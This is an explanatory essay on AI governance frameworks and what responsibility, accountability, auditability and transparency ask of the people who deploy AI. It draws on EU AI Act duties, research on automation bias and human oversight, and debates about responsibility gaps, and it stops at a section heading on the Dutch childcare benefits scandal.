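# Responsibility, accountability, auditability and transparency: frameworks for the human use of AI, and their critics

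## What are these frameworks, and whom do they bind?

Frameworks for the human use of artificial intelligence are sets of principles, standards and laws that place duties on the people and organisations who build or work with AI systems. Governments, companies and professional bodies have issued dozens of them since the mid-2010s. Four duties recur under slightly different names: responsibility, accountability, auditability and transparency. All four rest on a premise older than modern AI. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes a 1979 training manual in which IBM taught that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Businesses now leave many such decisions partly to software, but the people who draft the frameworks still want a human being to be answerable for them.

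The newest example is the ten Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders. King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the day. In September he had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, reports that guests from civil society and government also attended. The text was then developed in confidential discussions. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and philanthropy.

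Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrases all ten. According to the principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress, and caution at the frontier is common sense. AI must serve people and the environment. Power over the technology should be accountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply in both the physical and digital worlds. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. It should also create more fulfilling work and open up education to young and disadvantaged people.

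Most of that concerns what AI is for. The principle on human accountability bears most directly on how a system is used, and journalists have reported it in different words. Constantin writes that humans stay accountable. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), writes that they retain responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), writes that they are always in control, because the "stakes are ultimate". These demands differ, since a judge can be accountable for a sentence that a program in effect chose, and a technician can have complete control of a system without owing anyone an explanation.

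The most concrete version of the principle comes from a small technology site. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. On that reading, the principle applies to military commanders, courts and hospitals. It does not clearly apply to employers who reject job applicants or banks that refuse loans, which are the cases most people are likely to face.

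The ten principles are not legally binding on anyone. The Ditchley Foundation states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system"; the principles offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories, and says it is unclear whether the text is binding. But the foundation's announcement mentions only people who contributed, and Faisal describes a five-page document with no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The foundation's account is safer to rely on, since it published the principles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the absence of rules as an advantage. In remarks carried by The Straits Times, he valued the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

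Engineers need something more definite than these principles. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and described the work that remains for engineers, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning.

### Four roles and four principles in one hiring decision

Suppose an employer receives 900 applications for a dozen jobs and buys a tool that ranks them. The company that developed the tool and sells it is the provider. The employer, which uses the tool under its own authority, is the deployer. The recruiter who reads the ranking and decides whom to interview is the operator. (The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses "operator" more broadly, for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.) The 900 applicants are affected persons, because the recruiter makes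 decisions about them with the help of an AI system that they did not choose and may not know about.

Bonderud asks who is responsible if AI makes a poor choice, and names IT teams, executives, model builders and device manufacturers as possibilities. The list omits the recruiter, even though the recruiter sends the rejection.

Responsibility is the duty to see that people use the system properly, and it applies before anything goes wrong. The recruiter has to understand what the ranking measures and be willing to depart from it. The employer has to give the recruiter enough time and authority to do so.

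Accountability begins when someone questions a decision. If a rejected job applicant complains, for example, the employer must explain and justify the decision to a forum, meaning a body or person with the standing to judge the explanation and impose consequences, such as an employment tribunal or a regulator. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports a minimal consensus among scholars that accountability is a backward-looking relation between two parties that concerns conduct and results. An employer can therefore be responsible for years without being accountable, if no forum ever asks for an explanation.

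Auditability means leaving enough evidence for an outsider to check how people used the system and how it performed. For the hiring tool, the evidence would include the scores, the software version that produced them, and the times the recruiter overruled the tool. Transparency means telling the relevant people that the employer uses such a tool, what it does, and how much its ranking counts.

The four depend on one another in practice. An applicant who never hears of the tool has no reason to complain about it, so a failure of transparency can prevent accountability. If no records were kept, a tribunal that hears a complaint two years later has only the recruiter's memory to rely on.

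Records cannot settle every question of accountability, and the history of the idea helps explain why. Cranefield and Oren draw on the political scientists Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, who traced accountability to two separate roots. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence; those who failed could face trial, exile or death. Their accounts had to be persuasive, because citizens could disagree about the standards for judging them. The managerial kind of accountability grew out of checking the books of stewards who ran other people's estates, where clear standards determined whether an account was true. A rejected job applicant may need both kinds. A log can establish that the hiring tool ranked her 412th, but people can still disagree about whether that rank was a fair reason not to read her application.

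### How the list passed from the algorithm to its user

The principles began as requirements for algorithms rather than duties for users. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an algorithm that takes over work with a social function, such as screening mortgage applications, must meet the criteria we already apply to humans in the same job. They listed responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and a tendency not to drive innocent victims to helpless frustration. Nearly all of these are qualities to build into a machine. Responsibility is the exception, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a person to take the blame when the system fails. They left open whether that should be the programmer or the end user.

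The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, shifted responsibility towards organisations. In January 2017, its US policy council issued seven principles, which listed accountability and auditability separately. Under the accountability principle, an institution is responsible for the decisions of the algorithms it uses, even if it cannot explain in detail how they reached their results. This rule is demanding for deployers, since the employer in the example could not defend itself by saying that the provider keeps the ranking formula secret.

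The computer scientist Virginia Dignum uses the terms differently. Her 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* rests on accountability, responsibility and transparency. In it, accountability requires the system to be able to explain and justify its decisions to users and others, while responsibility belongs to people. Two well-known frameworks published two years apart therefore use "accountability" in different senses, one for a duty of the institution and the other, Dignum's, for a capacity of the software. Cranefield and Oren have since gone further in Dignum's direction, with a research agenda for software agents that give accounts of themselves and demand accounts from others.

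Governments mostly sided with the ACM. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They hold "AI actors", meaning those who develop, deploy or operate a system, accountable for its proper functioning according to their roles. The revision also made traceability, which means keeping a record of data, processes and decisions, part of accountability. The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel must exercise judgement and care and remain responsible for the use of AI. "Governable" means that systems must be designed so that people can disengage or deactivate one that misbehaves.

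The Defense Department's mixture is typical. Only people can carry out one part of each of the four principles, and another part depends on how the provider built the tool, as the hiring case shows.

| Principle | What the people must do | What the tool must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The recruiter checks the ranking against the applications and departs from it where it looks wrong | A recruiter can reorder or set aside the ranking |
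| Accountability | The employer justifies a rejection to a tribunal or regulator | Someone can find out what drove a given score |
| Auditability | The employer keeps the records and lets an outsider examine them | The software logs inputs, scores and its own version |
| Transparency | The employer tells applicants about the tool and its weight in the decision | The provider can document what the tool measures and where it fails |

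An operator cannot change anything in the right-hand column. If the provider left out the logs, the recruiter cannot produce them, however diligent they are. A framework that addresses only users therefore assumes a good deal of work by others.

### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the principles for AI that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued, most of them in the preceding five years. They collected 84 documents and coded them by hand into eleven themes. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), transparency appeared in 87% of the documents, justice and fairness in 81%, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 71% each, and privacy in 56%. Beneficence appeared in 49%, freedom and autonomy in 40%, trust in 33%, sustainability in 17%, dignity in 15% and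 solidarity in 7%.

Jobin and colleagues described the result as a global convergence around the five most common principles, but they included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which excluded guidelines available only in languages such as Chinese or Arabic. Agreement was also incomplete among the documents they included. About three in ten had nothing under the heading of responsibility, and auditability had no heading of its own.

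*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reported higher figures. Of the 36 prominent documents it compared, 97% contained something on accountability, 94% on transparency and explainability, and 69% on human control of technology. Fjeld's team chose fewer and better-known texts and defined accountability broadly enough to include auditing, impact assessment, appeals and legal liability, so the difference between the earlier survey's 71% and this 97% should not be read as a rise within a year. The percentages depend heavily on how broadly coders define each term. Both surveys also predate the spread of chatbots and AI agents, and they are best read as a record of how the vocabulary settled.

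Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that the documents agreed on little beyond vocabulary. They found differences in what the principles mean, why they matter, how to carry them out, and which actors they concern. The last difference matters most for determining who is bound. Two hiring guidelines coded alike under "transparency" may bind different actors, with one requiring the employer to put a sentence on its careers page and the other requiring the provider to open its model to an auditor.

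Accountability is no more clearly defined. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. Frameworks for AI borrowed the term from the same literature, along with its ambiguity.

Vague wording can be defended on the grounds that competitors can agree on it and that it may outlast the technology of its time. The Dumfries House text brought together companies that compete fiercely, and LaCasse reports a speech in which the King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the disagreements were or which words hide them, which is awkward for a document that asks for transparency.

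### Soft law, standards and binding law

The same principle can appear in three legal forms, and the form determines who has to obey it. Soft law consists of published rules or principles that carry no legal penalty. The Dumfries House Principles are soft law, and so are the OECD's, which are a recommendation to governments. A standard is a more detailed technical or management specification from a standards body, against which an organisation can have its practices checked. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how to manage AI within an organisation. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but a customer can write one into a contract, and a legislature can refer to one in a statute. Binding law is law that a court or regulator can enforce.

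Transparency in hiring can take all three forms. In soft law, it is a principle that AI should be transparent by design. In a management standard, it is a procedure in which a named person decides what to tell applicants about the tool, and a file records that they were told. In law, it is a duty. The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk systems, a listed group of sensitive uses, and deployers' duties include telling people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them.

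Some arrangements fall between these forms. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI developers agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the government's AI task force has since set deadlines for four of its promises. LaCasse reports that the companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The deadlines help by making broken promises easier to spot, but they do not make the promises legally binding.

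An organisation can also make soft law binding on its own staff. The Defense Department's five principles are not a statute, but the department can write them into orders and contracts, and a member of staff who disregards an order answers to a superior. Private employers can do the same through a staff policy. Most operators encounter a framework in this way. The EU AI Act puts its main duties on providers and deployers, so an employed recruiter will usually receive them as instructions from the employer. Doctors and lawyers are more exposed, because a professional body can discipline them personally for how they used the tool.

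## What does responsibility require of the person using the system?

Holding someone responsible for a result is fair only if they knew or should have known what they were doing, they had enough control to act differently, and the matter was theirs to deal with, usually because an organisation had given them the job. The first two conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did through certain kinds of ignorance or under compulsion. The third matters most in organisations, where several people may notice a problem and each assume that a colleague will handle it.

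An employer can prepare for each condition in advance. For the recruiter with 900 applications and a tool that ranks them, a defined role means the employer names her, rather than "the HR team", as the owner of the shortlist. Knowledge means she is trained in what the ranking measures and which applicants the tool tends to rank wrongly. Control means she may override the ranking without asking permission and has time to do so. The employer also needs to set limits on use. If the provider tested the tool only on applications for warehouse jobs, nobody knows how well it ranks accountants.

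The time needed for review is easy to overlook. Reading 900 applications for five minutes each takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks. If the employer allows one day, the recruiter has about 30 seconds per application. Even with a role, training and formal authority, she can then do little in practice except approve the ranking.

Her own duties are to learn the tool's limits, read the application as well as the score, depart from the ranking where the evidence contradicts it, keep to the permitted uses, and report results that look wrong. Whether she can carry them out depends mostly on her employer and the provider. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists similar conditions for oversight, including what overseers can know and affect, whether they can stay attentive, and what motivates them. Where these conditions are missing, overseers may rubber-stamp the system's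 decisions and still bear responsibility for outcomes they could not influence.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act makes most of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems and places them on the deployer rather than the operator. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists these duties. They apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

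Paragraph 2 comes closest to requiring a named owner. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text does not mention time, so a regulator who objected to 30 seconds per application would have to argue that "support" includes time. Paragraph 3 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

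Paragraph 1 requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. Under paragraph 4, an employer that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An employer that ran accountants' applications through the warehouse tool would risk breaching both paragraphs.

Paragraph 5 requires the employer to monitor the system and sometimes to stop using it. If the employer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It may have such a reason if, for example, the recruiter notices that nearly every applicant over 50 ends up at the bottom of the ranking. After a serious incident, the employer must inform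 the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Other employers depend on staff to notice problems and feel able to report them.

Most of the remaining paragraphs support auditability, transparency and accountability. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them, and cooperate with the authorities. Public bodies must register their use and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Where the law requires a data protection impact assessment, deployers must use the provider's information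 to carry it out.

Paragraph 10 applies to police who search recorded footage for a suspect by face or another bodily feature. They need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and that a court can review. They don't need it for an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not use the match alone as the basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position.

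Article 14 governs the design of the tool, so it falls mainly on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it
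- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

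Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of that choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 leaves countering the bias largely to the provider, who can add a warning to the screen but has no control over the recruiter's workload or bonus. It is also unclear how an inspector would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

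### From ensuring AI literacy to supporting it

Article 4 applies more widely than Article 26 because it covers staff who use any AI system, including low-risk ones. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Legislators said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

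The comparison of old and new wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duty has weakened, but by less than "from ensuring to supporting" suggests. The old text already required only the organisation's best efforts, but it set the target that staff should know enough, which the new text drops. A regulator who could once ask whether staff met that target may now be shown only the course their employer offered. Article 26 still requires people overseeing high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, so the looser rule matters most for everyday tools, such as a chatbot that a manager uses to draft warning letters.

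The same regulation could also narrow Article 14. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where the Act's requirements, including human oversight, can be limited for AI in certain products whose own safety rules already give equal or better protection.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Legislators began to rely on human reviewers with little evidence that review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

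Green found problems with all three approaches. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and often they did not. London police judged face-recognition matches correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. None of the seven policies that called for meaningful input defined it. Green also reported one encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

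*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23).

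People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = -0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people classifying birds alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to buy tools for tasks they expect the tools to do better than their staff.

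In October 2026, the same team published a second analysis, limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = -0.35). This loss was larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different, so it doesn't establish that oversight is getting worse. AI agents searched for and coded the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

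Averages like these do not show how people perform when the AI is wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The experimenters had simulated the product, and a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases would be unusually poor. The figures therefore measure how strongly advice can sway people, not how often it misleads them in clinics.

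Training did not remove automation bias in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

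The trial's comparison group received correct advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Separating the two would have required a third group without AI. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Still, 20 hours of training is probably more than most employers would offer, and under the new Article 4 they could offer much less.

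Automation bias can occur even where AI assistance is useful overall. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On those averages, the feedback raises overall accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than about a quarter of cases. But the participants oversaw the AI poorly, because they became less accurate in the cases where they should have corrected it.

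Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Staff there could catch more errors because they have context that a written case leaves out, such as a phone call with the applicant. But they also have queues and targets, which could make them catch fewer.

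### Why a careful reviewer can achieve almost nothing

Review can fail even when the reviewer is reasonably good. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and catches 20 of the errors, but she also mistakenly overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 30 missed errors and 19 new ones, so 49 results are wrong, compared with 50 without her review.

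She wrongly overturned only 2% of the correct outputs, which doesn't sound careless. But correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group cancels a decent success rate on the small one. For N cases with E errors, a reviewer who catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs leaves

wrong results = (1 − c) × E + f × (N − E).

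Review reduces the number of wrong results only if c/f is greater than (N − E)/E. Here the threshold is 950/50, or 19, and the reviewer's ratio is 0.40/0.02, or 20. The table shows what happens when an employer changes one part of the arrangement. All the figures are assumptions, rounded to whole cases.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
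| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The reviewer described above | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| She catches 40 errors instead of 20 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| A colleague checks each of her 39 overrides, confirming 18 of the 20 good ones and 4 of the 19 bad ones | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| She reviews only 200 flagged cases, which contain 40 of the errors, and with more time per case catches 28 | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| A better tool makes only 20 errors, and she reviews as before | 12 | 20 | 32 |

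The last row is the biggest problem for policies that require human review. With the better tool and no reviewer, only 20 results would be wrong, so the same person, working as before, now adds 12 errors. Her employer would not discover this from the override log, which records that she disagreed with the tool but not whether she was right. The employer needs a sample of cases with known correct answers to measure both of her rates.

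The count also gives every mistake equal weight. A strong applicant who is wrongly rejected loses a chance at a job, while an unnecessary interview takes an hour of the employer's time. An employer could reasonably have the recruiter review only the rejections, accepting more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer wrongful rejections. There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An applicant with a two-year gap in employment because of cancer treatment may want someone to consider her circumstances, whatever the average error rate.

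Some trial evidence supports directing the reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped. And if all the models make the same mistake, a wrong answer may be rated green, which could make the physician more confident in it.

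Another option is to divide the task between the person and the AI, so that the person doesn't re-decide what the AI has already decided. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the work was divided this way, although that comparison is exploratory and doesn't prove cause. In hiring, the tool could check whether applicants hold a required licence while the recruiter judges their experience.

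The employer's incentives also matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and showing them its confidence and limits when they decide. It also recommends that overriding not harm the careers of overseers who have throughput targets. A recruiter whose manager counts shortlists per day loses time on every override, even if the staff policy encourages overriding.

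### Does using AI weaken the skills that oversight needs?

A reviewer has to judge a case without relying on the tool, and regular use of the tool may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

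Zhou points out that the study was observational, that the patients before and after differed, and that adjusting for the known differences may not have been enough. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure stayed about the same, so if doctors did lose skill, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

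*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in Norway, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. The change from the first period to the last was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

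Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the two studies differ. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool when the researchers tested them again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in their other procedures, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish arrangement is the relevant one for oversight, since an overseer normally keeps using the tool. But a Japanese study with a similar mixture of assisted and unassisted procedures found that detection without AI held steady over three years. That study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Okumura's team, analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre where half the rooms had the tool. The doctors may also have improved with practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

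Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, supported by one worrying result, but two larger studies did not find it. An employer can guard against it cheaply by having overseers decide some cases before they see the tool's output. These decisions would also give the employer the sample of independent judgements it needs to measure how well the overseers review.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

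If reviewers often lack the knowledge or control that responsibility requires, it may be unfair to blame them for harm and unclear who else to blame. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. We normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a learning system changes its behaviour during use, in ways that neither of them can foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

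Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps. In the hiring case, they would look like this:

- Culpability: the tool discriminates, but nobody was negligent or meant it to, so nobody deserves blame.
- Moral accountability: the recruiter cannot explain to the applicant, or to herself, why she rejected her.
- Public accountability: if the employer is a government department, citizens and their representatives cannot get an adequate explanation of how it chooses staff.
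- Active responsibility: the engineers, managers and recruiter do not see it as their job to prevent discrimination, or lack the means to do so.

The list is useful because the gaps need different remedies. A better explanation of the ranking could help the recruiter justify her decision, but it would not make anyone guilty. Training and a named owner address the last gap before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the technology and the institutions around it for "meaningful human control".

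Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for harm even if they don't make each decision to fire. By the same reasoning, an employer that chooses to use a ranking tool is responsible for the tool's rejections. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new technologies, because we can demand answers and changes in behaviour without first finding someone to condemn. In 2023 Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless, like some accidents, or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a lack of control over the machine's risks.

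For ordinary workplace tools, the sceptics have the better case. An employer that gives a recruiter 30 seconds per application and a provider that never tests its tool on older applicants have both made choices for which they can be held responsible. Matthias's argument is strongest when a system behaves in a way that careful testing could not have revealed. Even then, the organisation can owe compensation without being to blame, as manufacturers often do by law when their products injure people. But compensation does not give injured people someone to blame, which some of them want more than money.

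The more common danger may be that people blame the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots did not understand what was happening. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation that had left them with little practice in flying by hand.

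Green found the same risk in government policies on human oversight, which let vendors and agencies shift accountability for a faulty algorithm to front-line staff. A judge or caseworker who officially has "full discretion" is an obvious person to blame for following a bad score or overriding a good one.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.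 The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The safety operator bore some of the blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and given that person hours of monotonous monitoring, which people are known to do badly.

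## What does accountability require after a decision has been made?

A rejected applicant will get a useful explanation only if somebody is obliged to give her one and somebody else can act on a bad answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens divided the process of answering to a forum into three stages.

The employer first tells the forum what it did and why. It must be obliged to do so, because an actor who can choose what to disclose is likely to leave out the awkward parts. The forum then asks questions. A tribunal might ask why the employer ranked accountants with a tool that the provider had tested only on warehouse workers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may be favourable, and the employer may face formal consequences, such as a fine or damages, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

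Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. The forum need not impose them every time, or even have the power to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish an agency, for example, but they can publish findings that lead parliament to put pressure on a minister.

If any of these steps is missing, the employer is not accountable. An annual "responsible AI" report on its website is addressed to nobody in particular, and no reader can make the employer answer a question. A meeting where staff representatives can question the hiring manager goes further, but Bovens would call it consultation if nothing can happen to the employer as a result.

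### Applying the model to AI

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the model to AI and adds a final stage in which the people responsible for the system change it. He writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also finds that people who write about accountable AI tend to focus on requests for information and neglect the discussion that should follow.

His example of good practice has the same gap. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for other firms, to see whether it kept its promises about fairness. The company gave them information and technical help, and they agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problems before they published. Pymetrics passed, but the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company, and their only sanction was publication. The audit was useful evidence about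 the tool, but it did not make pymetrics answerable to the job candidates, who had no part in the process.

In Kun's bad example, the process failed at the first step. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a company's algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and used the scores to help decide pay and dismissals. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced a score, because the vendor kept the method secret. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the software.

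Some technologists would leave most of this to the market. In a 2025 book that Kun discusses, Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato say they want developers to release AI without asking permission and then improve it in response to customers. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons that they can leave England if they think he plunders too much. Another objection is that, in the hiring case, the provider's customer is the employer, so a rejected applicant cannot respond by switching providers.

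### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

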